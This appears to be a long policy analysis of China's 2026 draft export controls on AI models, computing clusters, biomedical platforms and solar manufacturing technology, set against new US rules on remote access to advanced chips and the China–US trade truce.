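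A ban would put these benefits at risk. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) warned in July that cutting off all new releases could badly damage China's competitiveness. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, people in the industry also warned regulators about tighter controls.

玉渊谭天 also argues that open weights improve safety. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer resources, so open weights allow researchers in many countries to find problems and build protective tools. The argument is sound but incomplete, because attackers can study the same weights.

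Others see the draft as a way to stop future releases. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. Gradient Flow had already advised readers in July not to take every future release for granted.

President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 offers support for both views. Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these two goals.

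Webster also argues that the government could already stop a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Trivium China pointed out in July that regulators had no standard procedure for blocking a model before its release. Both can be true, because officials could pressure a company they knew about, but no general rule required companies to report planned releases. The draft would create such a rule for restricted models, so officials would learn of each release in advance, and a company that published without a licence would be exporting illegally.

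The expectation that little will change is better supported for the near future, because the draft offers automatic licences and no ban followed the July reports of tougher limits. It is less reliable for predicting what the government would do if a new model alarmed it.

Webster doubts that political dissent would be the trigger. China already monitors its internet closely, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Webster considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests much more plausible, but notes that American and British government testers rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities.

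That could change with a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Trivium China describes two ways an open release could backfire on China. Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China, or attackers could use it against other countries, which would then blame China for releasing it. The published rules contain no exception for such a model. To stop its release, officials would have to withhold the automatic licence, persuade the developer to keep the weights private, or impose a temporary ban under the Foreign Trade Law.

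## Chinese AI firms with data centres, chip production or research abroad

Many Chinese AI companies train and run models on computers outside China, and some send their chip designs to foreign factories. Both practices can move restricted technology out of the country. MOFCOM proposes automatic licences for several such cases, but not for rented data centres. Many companies depend on these data centres, and the United States began to restrict them in November 2026.

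### Why companies compute abroad

Chinese developers go abroad mainly to use Nvidia's chips. The United States bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain other chips, but exporters still need a licence. Servers abroad also respond faster to foreign customers and can keep those customers' data in their region.

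A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign operator's data centre or build its own. American law long made renting easier. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian operator could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer that could not buy them itself.

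Building data centres abroad was harder for Chinese firms because, since November 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. Some companies had wondered whether the requirement still applied, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that it did (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). The same guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had until further notice, but it did not define which operators were genuine (Holland & Knight, 2026).

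Chinese AI companies that reportedly used chips abroad include Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report cited in Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026).

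In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of breaking American export rules. He said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, ChinaTechNews reported. Acquiring the servers would have required a licence, but BIS had generally treated remote use as outside its rules.

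### What the automatic licences cover

MOFCOM's spokesperson listed four activities involving other countries that would qualify for automatic licences: running a self-built data centre, manufacturing chips, doing joint research with foreign resources, and helping to set international standards. A company would need a licence only if the activity moved a restricted technology out of China.

For a data centre, that technology could be the software and network design that make a large cluster work, or the weights of a restricted model. A Chinese company that built a centre with 5,000 accelerator cards in Johor and ran a small model there would probably need no Chinese licence, because the cluster entry covers only clusters of more than 10,000 cards. With 20,000 cards, the company would have to file for an automatic licence.

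The spokesperson's term, 自建自营 ("self-built and self-operated"), does not clearly cover some common arrangements. A company might install its own servers in a rented hall that it operates but did not build, or share ownership with a Malaysian partner whose engineers can inspect the cluster software. The first arrangement has a better claim to an automatic licence because it gives outsiders little more access than a wholly owned building would.

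To have a chip made abroad, a designer sends the factory a file with the exact shape of every layer, which the factory uses to make the patterns it prints onto silicon. If the design is restricted, sending the file is an export, and the proposed automatic licence would cover it. The spokesperson mentioned trial production and manufacturing but not packaging, which a different company often does. A packager also needs part of the design to join several pieces of silicon into one processor, so the licence would be of limited use if it covered only the factory.

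The American rules are a bigger obstacle. Since 2025, foreign factories have generally had to presume that a logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer is a controlled AI chip. China's draft restricts chip designs at 14 nanometres or finer, so most processor designs that need a Chinese licence will also fall under this presumption. One way to overcome it is for an approved manufacturer or packager to confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

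The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese designer of a large AI processor could therefore get its automatic licence within days and still find no foreign factory allowed to make the chip.

### Joint research and standards

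If a laboratory in Beijing and a university in Singapore train an AI agent together on the university's computers, the laboratory could send restricted planning software for the project under an automatic licence. The word "joint" makes it less clear whether a Chinese company's own research centre in Singapore qualifies, because the company would be working only with its own subsidiary.

It is also unclear what happens after the project ends. Licensing the software to a local company, if the university wanted to do so, would no longer be research. MOFCOM could limit the automatic licence to the project and require the laboratory to apply again for commercial use. Otherwise, a company could describe an ordinary sale as a short research project followed by a free licence.

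MOFCOM promises "more convenience and support" for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China initiated. According to the spokesperson's answers, published by Xinhuanet, this covers capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. The spokesperson did not say what the extra support would be, so a company cannot yet base its plans on a partner's country being a member.

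In standard-setting, engineers from competing companies submit technical proposals to a committee. A Chinese engineer who proposes a way to link chips may have to explain a restricted technique to foreign competitors before the standard is public. An automatic licence would cover that disclosure. Once the standard is published, the technique would probably be exempt as AI technology in the public domain.

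Standards bodies often require companies to license any patents that others need to follow the standard. Companies do this after the committee has finished its work, and may continue for years. It would make sense to treat this licensing as part of standard-setting, because a company that promised to license its patents and then failed to get an export licence would break its promise to the committee.

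### Rented data centres

A data centre that a third party owns and runs does not fit the spokesperson's description because it is not self-built or self-operated. A company could still get an automatic licence to move a restricted model there, depending on how officials interpret the rest of the spokesperson's answer.

The company might first argue that it needs no licence, because it sends the files to its own account and gives the operator no right to use them. This argument is weakened by MOFCOM's treatment of moving technology to a company's own centre as an export that needs an automatic licence, since moving it to someone else's centre should then count too. The inference is not certain, because a "self-built" centre usually belongs to a foreign subsidiary, which is legally a separate recipient.

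A better argument is that the list of cases that qualify for automatic licences is open, because it ends with 等, which can mean "and so on", although it sometimes only closes a list. The separate rule on local deployment also offers automatic licences where the risk is relatively controllable, and gives the company's own cloud as an example. A company could ask for the same treatment if it alone held the encryption keys and the data centre's operator supplied only electricity, cooling and chips.

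Officials would have reason to refuse, because the operator's staff can reach the machines and a foreign court or government can order the operator to hand over data. Encryption helps protect stored files, but the chips normally have to work on decrypted weights. Some newer Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted in memory that the operator controls, but officials would have to trust an American company's security design.

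The final rule should therefore be stricter when the data centre's operator has more access to the company's technology. Renting a locked room for the company's own servers poses much less risk than using a cloud service whose staff manage the software. If the final text only distinguishes owned centres from rented ones, the company would have to go through the ordinary licensing procedure in both these cases.

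### A model trained partly in Malaysia

Another problem with training abroad is that the finished weights may never have been in China. Suppose a Beijing company is training a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, 500 billion of them active. It trains the model on 20 trillion tokens in Beijing, then sends it to Johor to train on another 20 trillion. Each half takes 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10^25 operations. The second half would take about 145 days on 12,000 H100 chips.

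| Movement | Export of restricted technology under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Cluster software goes to Johor | Yes, because the cluster has more than 10,000 cards |
| Training code goes to Johor | Only if it counts as a "core technology" of a restricted model |
| Half-trained weights go to Johor | Probably not |
| Engineers in Beijing direct the run | Possibly, if they teach restricted methods to staff in Johor |
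| Finished weights go to Beijing | No, since they enter China |
| Finished weights go from Beijing to a customer in Jakarta | Yes |
| Finished weights go from Johor to the same customer | Not on a literal reading |

The half-trained model is below the limits of 10^26 operations and 2 trillion parameters, and an unfinished model is unlikely to rank in the world's top ten. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the computation limit, but it passed that limit in Malaysia. A company could therefore avoid sending a restricted model out of China by splitting a training run between two countries.

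This would not work for every model. The starting weights of a model with 2.5 trillion parameters would meet the size threshold from the first day of training, and arguably even before it, when they are only random numbers and a foreign recipient could learn almost nothing from them. Weights already trained on important data would also be restricted from the start.

#### Whether the finished weights were ever inside China

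The argument for treating the finished weights as foreign is that, under the Regulations and MOFCOM's test, an export has to start inside China. The finished weights first existed on a disk in Johor, so sending them to Jakarta moves them between two foreign countries. American export rules explicitly cover many such transfers, but neither the Regulations nor MOFCOM's answers contain a comparable rule for the Catalogue.

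The case against is based on where the technology originated. Half the training happened in Beijing, engineers there designed the model, and a company there owns it. MOFCOM's registration rule refers to licensing "domestic technology" for use abroad, which could mean technology that belongs to a Chinese company. The authorities also reversed Meta's purchase of Manus after Manus's developers had moved to Singapore, although they did so through investment review.

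The first reading fits the wording better, but the second fits the rule's purpose, which is to keep strong models in China. The first would give companies a reason to leave those models abroad. A company that keeps the finished weights in Johor can argue that it needs no licence, but if it brings them home, any copy it later sends out from Beijing is an export.

Keeping identical copies in both places makes enforcement even harder, because an official would need the transfer logs to tell whether a customer's copy came from Beijing or Johor. MOFCOM could avoid this problem by attaching conditions to the first licence. For example, a licence to export the cluster software could require the company to apply again before giving the finished model to anyone else.

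### The American rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended much of Chinese companies' freedom to rent advanced American chips remotely. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to make it harder for them to train advanced models on those chips. It applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

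Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

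At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need about four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for fine-tuning, experiments and smaller models, but not for training a leading model in a reasonable time. The cluster in the Malaysian example would be almost 16 times the threshold.

Several provisions make the rule hard to avoid, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule combines the capacity of data centres that are linked to share work, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It also covers later changes in use, such as when an operator buys chips for a local bank and then rents them to a Chinese developer. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them.

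Operators that already supplied more than the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that they must check their customers' direct and indirect ownership. The rule still applies if a Chinese developer rents through a Singapore subsidiary, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China.

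The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Singapore's government responded that it was consulting affected companies and did not condone using ties to the country to get around other countries' laws.

### The expected delay at Moonshot

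Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter said in the report carried by The Business Times. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would then come out in July 2027 or later, instead of around January 2027.

This forecast, which comes from unnamed sources, is the worst case. The rule requires licences but does not ban all renting, and Moonshot could still use capacity below the threshold. But the forecast is plausible because the company rents its training chips and cannot easily replace thousands of them in China.

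Zhipu (Z.ai) is a less clear example. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The model was already behind schedule before the rule took effect, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. One source said the new restrictions could delay it further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If a chip shortage leads other companies to build smaller models too, fewer Chinese models will reach the draft's size threshold, and its top-ten test will matter more.

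Data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Lower Chinese demand may explain part of the fall, but rental prices also change as new chips become available.

### Whether the two governments' demands conflict

A company can comply with both governments' rules by getting every licence it needs or by abandoning the project, because neither government orders an export that the other forbids. But one government's rules often make it difficult to use the arrangement that is easiest under the other's.

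| Arrangement in Malaysia | China's draft | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's own centre with new Nvidia chips | Automatic licence for restricted technology | Licence for the chips |
| Rented centre supplying more than about 760 H100s | Restricted technology may need an ordinary licence | Licence for the supplier or operator |
| Rented centre supplying fewer | Restricted technology may need an ordinary licence | No licence for remote access, but new chips may need one |

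China favours data centres that Chinese companies control, because the companies' technology is safer there, but the United States objects to Chinese control of the chips in them. A company could use Huawei chips in its own centre instead. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend processors could break American rules, since the processors were probably made with American technology.

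For recommendation systems, Chinese controls may be stricter than American ones. The American rule exempts commercial systems that suggest products or videos, so ByteDance could rent a large cluster in Johor for a video feed. But China has restricted exports of personalised recommendation technology since 2020, and MOFCOM described automatic licences only for the 40 proposed additions. ByteDance could therefore need an ordinary Chinese licence to move the algorithm from Beijing.

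A real legal conflict is more likely over information. American rules give operators reason to ask who owns a Chinese customer and how it will use the chips, while China has begun to oppose some foreign investigations of its companies. On 19 August 2026, China's Ministry of Justice found that European Union investigators had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction over the retailer JD.com, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen authorities (2026).

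That case involved a foreign authority investigating a Chinese company, so a landlord's ordinary questions about a customer's ownership are unlikely to cause trouble. The risk would be greater if American officials asked for training records or source code as part of a licence application, because handing these over could itself count as exporting restricted technology. A Chinese company should consult lawyers in both countries before answering.

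### What a company has to check, record and file

For operators, Morrison Foerster recommends reviewing customer checks, contracts and compliance procedures, and considering whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. Their Chinese tenants need matching information. Combined with MOFCOM's rules, this gives a company planning to train in Malaysia the following tasks:

| Stage | For China | For the United States |
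|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | Compare the software, weights and chip designs with the 40 new entries and the existing Catalogue | Calculate the site's TPP, including linked centres and other Chinese tenants |
| Before sending files | Register if a trigger applies; once the revised Catalogue is in force, get any licence needed | Give the operator accurate ownership details and confirm that it has any licence it needs |
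| During training | Record which files left China and how much computation each version had used | Record the number and type of chips, and any change in their use |
| Before moving the finished model | Record where the weights were created and where each copy is going | Check whether the new site would exceed the threshold |

A Beijing company may already have to register if its Malaysian subsidiary owns the data centre and uses software from Beijing. If the Beijing company rents the servers itself and concludes that it need not register, a short written explanation would help if officials later disagreed.

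The American government's Entity List restricts listed companies' access to American goods. A rule that would extend these restrictions to certain affiliates of those companies is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). If the suspension ends, a foreign subsidiary that is not on the list itself could lose access to American chips.

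Contracts should also cover what happens if the operator does not get its American licence by 17 February. The tenant would need time to save its work and delete its files. At 14 bytes per parameter, a saved copy of the half-trained model in the Malaysian example takes up 21 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about five hours.

Where the company sends the files matters more than how long the transfer takes. If it brings them back to Beijing and later sends them to a new centre in another country, it exports them from China a second time. By then, the model may be over a threshold or the revised Catalogue may be in force. Sending the files directly from Johor to the new centre would avoid a second export, on a literal reading of MOFCOM's test.

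## The biomedicine and solar items

The draft's remaining 17 entries cover drug development and solar manufacturing. Drug companies could still license four of the five biomedical technologies to foreign partners with little or no paperwork. Solar companies would have less freedom, because MOFCOM's spokesperson offered them no automatic licences.

The draft prohibits five solar technologies and restricts seven, according to *限制出口与新行业规范同步征求意见* (2026), by the Chinese broker CITIC Securities. It has three prohibitions and two restrictions in biomedicine, which leaves six prohibitions and 17 restrictions for AI.

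### The five biomedical technologies

| Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Genetically modifying disease-causing microbes and enhancing their traits | Prohibited |
| Process platforms for cell and gene therapy | Prohibited, but only for transfers of ownership |
| Process platforms for small nucleic acid drugs | Prohibited, but only for transfers of ownership |
| Finding and validating new targets for cell and gene therapy | Restricted |
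| Finding and validating new targets for small nucleic acid drugs | Restricted |

The first entry concerns what scientists often call gain-of-function research. Laboratories do this work to learn how a microbe might become more dangerous, but an accident or deliberate misuse could start an outbreak. The ban covers the technology but not finished products such as vaccines.

In CAR-T, a common form of cell therapy, a laboratory takes immune cells from a patient, adds a gene that helps them recognise cancer cells, and returns them to the patient. Gene therapy adds or repairs a gene. Small nucleic acid drugs are short strands of genetic material, such as siRNA, which stops cells from making a particular protein. Yicai Global mentions only siRNA, but the Chinese term can also include other types, so the item's exact scope is uncertain.

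A process platform is the set of methods a company uses to develop and make many such treatments. In 邹's *细胞基因治疗和小核酸药迎出口新规* (2026), Kang Zisheng of the investment firm Haoyue Capital compares the platform to a hen and each drug to an egg. A company can often reuse the platform for a new drug by changing the target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on.

The target entries cover methods for finding such molecules and showing that acting on them helps patients. In 新华网's wording, the cell and gene therapy entry covers only "universal" treatments, which usually means those that companies make from donors' cells for many patients. A method that works only for treatments made from each patient's own cells might therefore fall outside the entry.

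### Selling a platform or licensing it

The industry's first concern was whether the draft covered licensing deals, 财新网's *禁止出口目录拟增列部分生物医药技术，涉及CGT、小核酸等* (2026) reported. The answer depends on the technology:

| Technology | Sale to a foreign company | Licence to a foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| Process platforms | Prohibited | Outside the controls |
| Target discovery and validation | Ordinary export licence | Automatic export licence |
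| Modification of microbes | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Automatic licences apply to target-method licensing deals that leave ownership in China, while platform licensing needs no export licence. Global Times doesn't distinguish between the two, reporting that automatic licences apply to licensing deals that leave ownership in China.

Suppose a company in Suzhou owns an siRNA platform. It could license the platform to a Swiss drugmaker, or use it to develop and manufacture drugs for the Swiss company under contract. It could not sell the platform's patents and trade secrets, or exchange the platform for shares in a foreign company. Wang Han, a partner at Huiye Law Firm, gives such a share exchange as a typical transfer of ownership.

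Wang sees the main legal risk in contracts that are labelled as licences but effectively transfer ownership. If the Swiss company received permanent, irrevocable and fully exclusive rights, and the Suzhou company could no longer use or improve its own platform, little of its ownership would remain. Wang expects officials to examine such contracts closely during the temporary registration period.

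Two earlier deals show the difference. Legend Biotech gave the American drugmaker Janssen exclusive rights to develop, make and sell a CAR-T treatment outside Greater China, but kept the core intellectual property. A similar deal would still be possible under the draft. In 2023 AstraZeneca agreed to buy all of Gracell, a Chinese cell therapy company, including its FasTCAR platform, for about $1.2 billion.

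It is less certain that the draft would stop a purchase like that of Gracell. The buyer acquires the company's shares, and the platform can stay with the same Chinese subsidiary. The registration rules list a transfer of ownership and a change of control separately, and Yicai Global describes the platform ban as covering only transfers of ownership. On a narrow reading, the purchase would be legal, but then any foreign company could get around the ban by buying the platform's owner. Liu (2026), in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*, reads the draft as blocking such purchases, and so does Kang. That reading fits the ban's purpose better, but the final text should state explicitly that such purchases are covered.

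### What is at stake for drug companies

Overseas licensing deals for new Chinese drugs exceeded $130 billion in 2025, according to Global Times, and about 30% of new drugs in development worldwide come from China. Such totals usually include payments that are due only if a drug succeeds, so companies have so far received much less. Even so, many Chinese biotech companies depend on the first payments from these deals to fund their research. An ordinary licensing requirement would have required a government review before each negotiation.

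Most deals also concern single drugs, which the platform ban does not cover. Kang therefore expects little effect for some time. He believes companies can no longer license out whole platforms, but this contradicts the spokesperson's answer.

The ban may affect investors in young companies more. Zhu Haidan, an analyst at Frost & Sullivan, says they can no longer count on a foreign buyer for the whole company and may have to recover their money through a series of partnerships. One option is a "NewCo" deal, in which a Chinese company licenses the foreign rights to a group of drugs to a new company abroad in return for cash and shares. Zhu thinks these deals remain possible, but the Chinese company would have to contribute only rights to the drugs and keep the platform.

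### Emergencies, aid and joint research

The spokesperson promised automatic licences for exports of restricted technology needed for public health emergencies, humanitarian aid or joint research with foreign resources. In biomedicine, this helps only with the two target entries. A Chinese laboratory could quickly share a way of finding siRNA targets with a university in Brazil during an epidemic, even if their deal was not a licensing agreement.

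The exception does not cover the ban on exporting technology for modifying microbes, so a foreign vaccine institute could not obtain it from China even in a pandemic unless the ministries add an exception to the final text. The choice is defensible because an emergency does not make the technology safer, but it limits the kind of help China could offer.

### Twelve technologies along the solar production chain

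Most solar panels start as polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Manufacturers melt it, pull it into single-crystal rods and slice the rods into wafers. They turn each wafer into a cell, which generates electricity, and connect many cells into a panel, or module. The draft covers every stage up to the cell, as well as the newest types of module.

| Stage | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
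| Polysilicon | Silane fluidised-bed lines of at least 20,000 tonnes a year; fluidised-bed cold hydrogenation with at least 250,000 tonnes of trichlorosilane a year per line | Engineering for lines of at least 30,000 tonnes a year; reduction in furnaces that each make at least 800 tonnes a year |
| Rods | – | Pulling single-crystal rods; machining them |
| Wafers | Wafers no more than 70 micrometres thick | Ultra-thin, large wafers |
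| Cells and modules | Edge passivation; perovskite and tandem modules | TOPCon and back-contact cells; heterojunction cells |

Most factories make polysilicon by the Siemens process, in which silicon from trichlorosilane gas builds up on hot rods inside a furnace. In a fluidised bed, silicon from silane gas builds up on small grains floating in the gas stream, which takes much less energy. A draft Chinese standard that CITIC summarises would limit new plants to 37 kilowatt-hours per kilogram with trichlorosilane and 15 with silane. Cold hydrogenation recycles by-products into trichlorosilane.

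These thresholds are high by foreign standards but ordinary in China. The energy specialist Lü Jinbiao said in 东方财富网's *中国拟对12项光伏技术出口管制* (2026) that China has about 3.5 million tonnes of advanced capacity, with 3 million tonnes on lines of the 30,000-tonne type and the rest on 20,000-tonne silane lines. In polysilicon, the listed technologies therefore include the standard equipment of China's modern factories, although MOFCOM describes the listed solar technologies as limited in scope.

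A threshold per line is also easy to avoid. A Chinese engineering company could build two 29,000-tonne lines for a foreign customer and stay below the limit for polysilicon engineering. But it would also have to use furnaces that make less than 800 tonnes a year and a smaller recycling unit, so the plant would cost somewhat more to build and run.

The prohibited wafers are 70 micrometres thick, which is about the thickness of a human hair and roughly half that of most wafers in use today. Edge passivation coats the edges of a cell, where the cell would otherwise lose some of its current.

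### The cell types

The draft restricts three designs that improve on the ordinary silicon cell:

- **TOPCon** cells have an extremely thin oxide layer that reduces losses where metal contacts meet the silicon.
- **Back-contact** cells (XBC) have all their metal contacts on the back, so that none of them shade the front.
- **Heterojunction** cells (HJT) have a crystalline wafer between thin layers of non-crystalline silicon, which reduce losses at its surface.

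Perovskites are a different class of crystal that factories can apply as a thin coating. A tandem cell combines a perovskite layer with a silicon one, and each absorbs a different part of sunlight. The draft standard would require new tandem panels to be at least 27% efficient and new TOPCon panels at least 24.2%. At those minimums, a tandem panel would produce about 12% more power than a TOPCon panel of the same size.

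According to *China proposes ban on exports of perovskite, tandem solar manufacturing technology* (Shaw, 2026), the ban covers only selected high-efficiency technologies for perovskite and tandem manufacturing. Companies could therefore still export less advanced perovskite methods.

The heterojunction entry may also be narrower than its name suggests. 东方财富网 quotes a threshold that applies to "P-type" cells with an efficiency of at least 23% under sunlight at ground level, or 20.5% under sunlight outside the atmosphere. P-type cells tend to withstand radiation in space better than the N-type cells in most new panels on the ground. If this is the only threshold, a company could export a production line for ordinary N-type heterojunction panels without a licence. Neither CITIC nor AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions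 such a limit.

### Equipment and factories abroad

The draft covers 17 classes of solar production equipment but not solar panels, because a buyer can learn little from a panel about how to make another one cheaply. The design and settings of a production machine contain much of the process. A buyer who receives a coating machine with the right settings for temperature, gas flow and timing can start producing cells without developing the method.

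The equipment classes include fluidised beds, crystal-pulling furnaces, wafer-slicing machines and several kinds of coating machine. The draft covers them only if they incorporate technology that meets a threshold, and other solar equipment can generally still be exported freely.

This condition will be hard to apply to machines that can make several kinds of cell. A manufacturer might ship a coating machine with settings for an older design and later send its customer the settings for TOPCon. The machine may not have needed an export licence, but the new settings would be restricted technology. Officials could also decide that the machine needed a licence from the start because it could make TOPCon cells.

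MOFCOM says companies must apply for a licence to export, install, adjust, improve or upgrade a production line that involves listed technology. A Chinese company that wants to build a TOPCon factory in Turkey would therefore need to follow the ordinary two-round procedure. If it already runs a factory there that makes an older cell design, it could continue production but would need a licence to convert the factory to TOPCon.

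The spokesperson made no exception for a Chinese manufacturer's own factories abroad. No licences would be available for the prohibited technologies. A company that wanted to sell advanced tandem panels in the United States would have to make them in China and pay any American tariffs, unless it developed the process outside China.

### The wafer proposal of 2022

The ministries left their 2022 proposal on solar wafers out of the 2023 Catalogue. Manufacturers had objected that the technology was not hard to master and that foreign companies were already working on alternatives, according to CITIC.

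CITIC attributes the change since then to changes in the industry. In 2022 Chinese companies were expanding and the technology was changing quickly, so export controls would have hurt them abroad. Now the leading cell designs have matured, China is far ahead, and its factories can make more than they can sell. Limiting new foreign capacity would help with that surplus.

The earlier objection remains, since foreign companies can still develop alternatives and already own some of the newest technology. In 2025, for example, the Chinese manufacturer Trinasolar licensed perovskite patents from the British company Oxford PV.

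### Security or an industrial lead

CSET's translation of the 2023 Catalogue lists national security, the public interest, human health and international treaties among the grounds for controls. Keeping an industrial lead is not among them, so the ministries have a reason to present an economic measure as a security one.

The security case for the microbe entry is strong, but it does not extend to the drug platforms. A foreign company with a licence can use a platform as fully as its owner, so if the platforms were dangerous, the draft would have to control licensing too. The ban on ownership transfers makes sense mainly as a way to keep future drugs and profits in China. Shao Liming, a pharmacy professor at Fudan University, told 邹 that the revision was mainly about industrial security, and Zhu also distinguishes the biosecurity aim of the microbe entry from the industrial aim of the others.

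For the solar items, MOFCOM cites the technologies' growing use in aerospace, defence, unmanned equipment and high-security infrastructure, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*对于拟增列的光伏技术，主要有哪些考虑？商务部回应*, 2026). The heterojunction threshold supports this, because it involves a test under sunlight outside the atmosphere, which matters only for space. Perovskite tandem cells are also candidates for satellites. 东方财富网 notes that Tesla and SpaceX each plan to build 100 gigawatts of solar manufacturing capacity, with SpaceX's intended for use in space. It adds that Elon Musk's representatives had visited Chinese solar companies.

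The security case is weakest for polysilicon. A satellite works equally well whether its silicon came from a large production line or a small one. At about 2 grams of silicon per watt, a line that makes 30,000 tonnes a year can supply 15 gigawatts of panels annually, far more than the world's satellites need. Line size mainly affects cost, which matters to competitors in ground-based solar.

Chinese industry says this fairly openly. In *光伏技术出口管控并非设置“拦路虎”* (2026), the China Photovoltaic Industry Association complains that some countries require foreign investors to share core processes and bar them from majority ownership. The association wants to protect an industry with more than 90% of world capacity in polysilicon, wafers and cells, and 76% in modules. It also assures companies that control does not mean prohibition and that officials usually approve normal applications. That may be true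 of the seven restricted technologies, but five others are prohibited.

In *让地球更清洁，行业更健康* (2026), Chen Gang accepts that equipment makers will suffer in the short term but expects the industry to gain. Chen chairs Aiko, which makes back-contact cells and would benefit if foreign rivals could not easily buy the technology. Unnamed solar executives in Global Times and 东方财富网 defend the draft in nearly the same words as Chen, so their comments add little independent support.

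Foreign observers mostly see an attempt to preserve China's dominance. AsiaOne cites analysts who see the same motive in earlier Chinese curbs on solar technology for India, which is trying to build its own industry. Huang (2026), in *How China’s HJT curb accelerates domestic consolidation and redefines solar competition*, described reported plans to control heterojunction equipment as more than a trade measure.

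The effect on foreign manufacturers may be smaller than either side suggests. Tan Youru, an analyst at BloombergNEF, told 东方财富网 that these manufacturers could still buy good equipment slightly below China's best, and that experience, energy costs and skilled workers also matter. A polysilicon plant in Oman opened in February 2026 with Chinese equipment, engineering and managers, but it has since stopped production because its costs were too high.

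## The draft in relations between China and the United States

The ministries published the draft during a trade truce, three weeks after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. At that visit, the two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on some goods and hold talks on AI. Partly because of this timing, observers disagree about the draft's purpose. MOFCOM calls it routine, while others see it as a bargaining tool, a way to protect Chinese technology, or a first step towards controlling dangerous AI.

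### The truce and the summits

In spring 2025 China and the United States raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, then lowered them while they negotiated. A second confrontation that autumn, over export controls, led to the current truce.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing, and the two governments then set up a Board of Trade |
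| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington |
| 16 October 2026 | The Chinese ministries publish the draft |
| 16 November 2026 | The United States announces its rule on remote access to chips |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| Mid-December 2026 | They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | The extended truce expires |

The tariff cuts cover $30 billion of "non-sensitive goods" in each direction, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China would cut tariffs on some American farm products, and the United States would cut them mostly on consumer goods. The two governments therefore left AI and chips out of the tariff deal.

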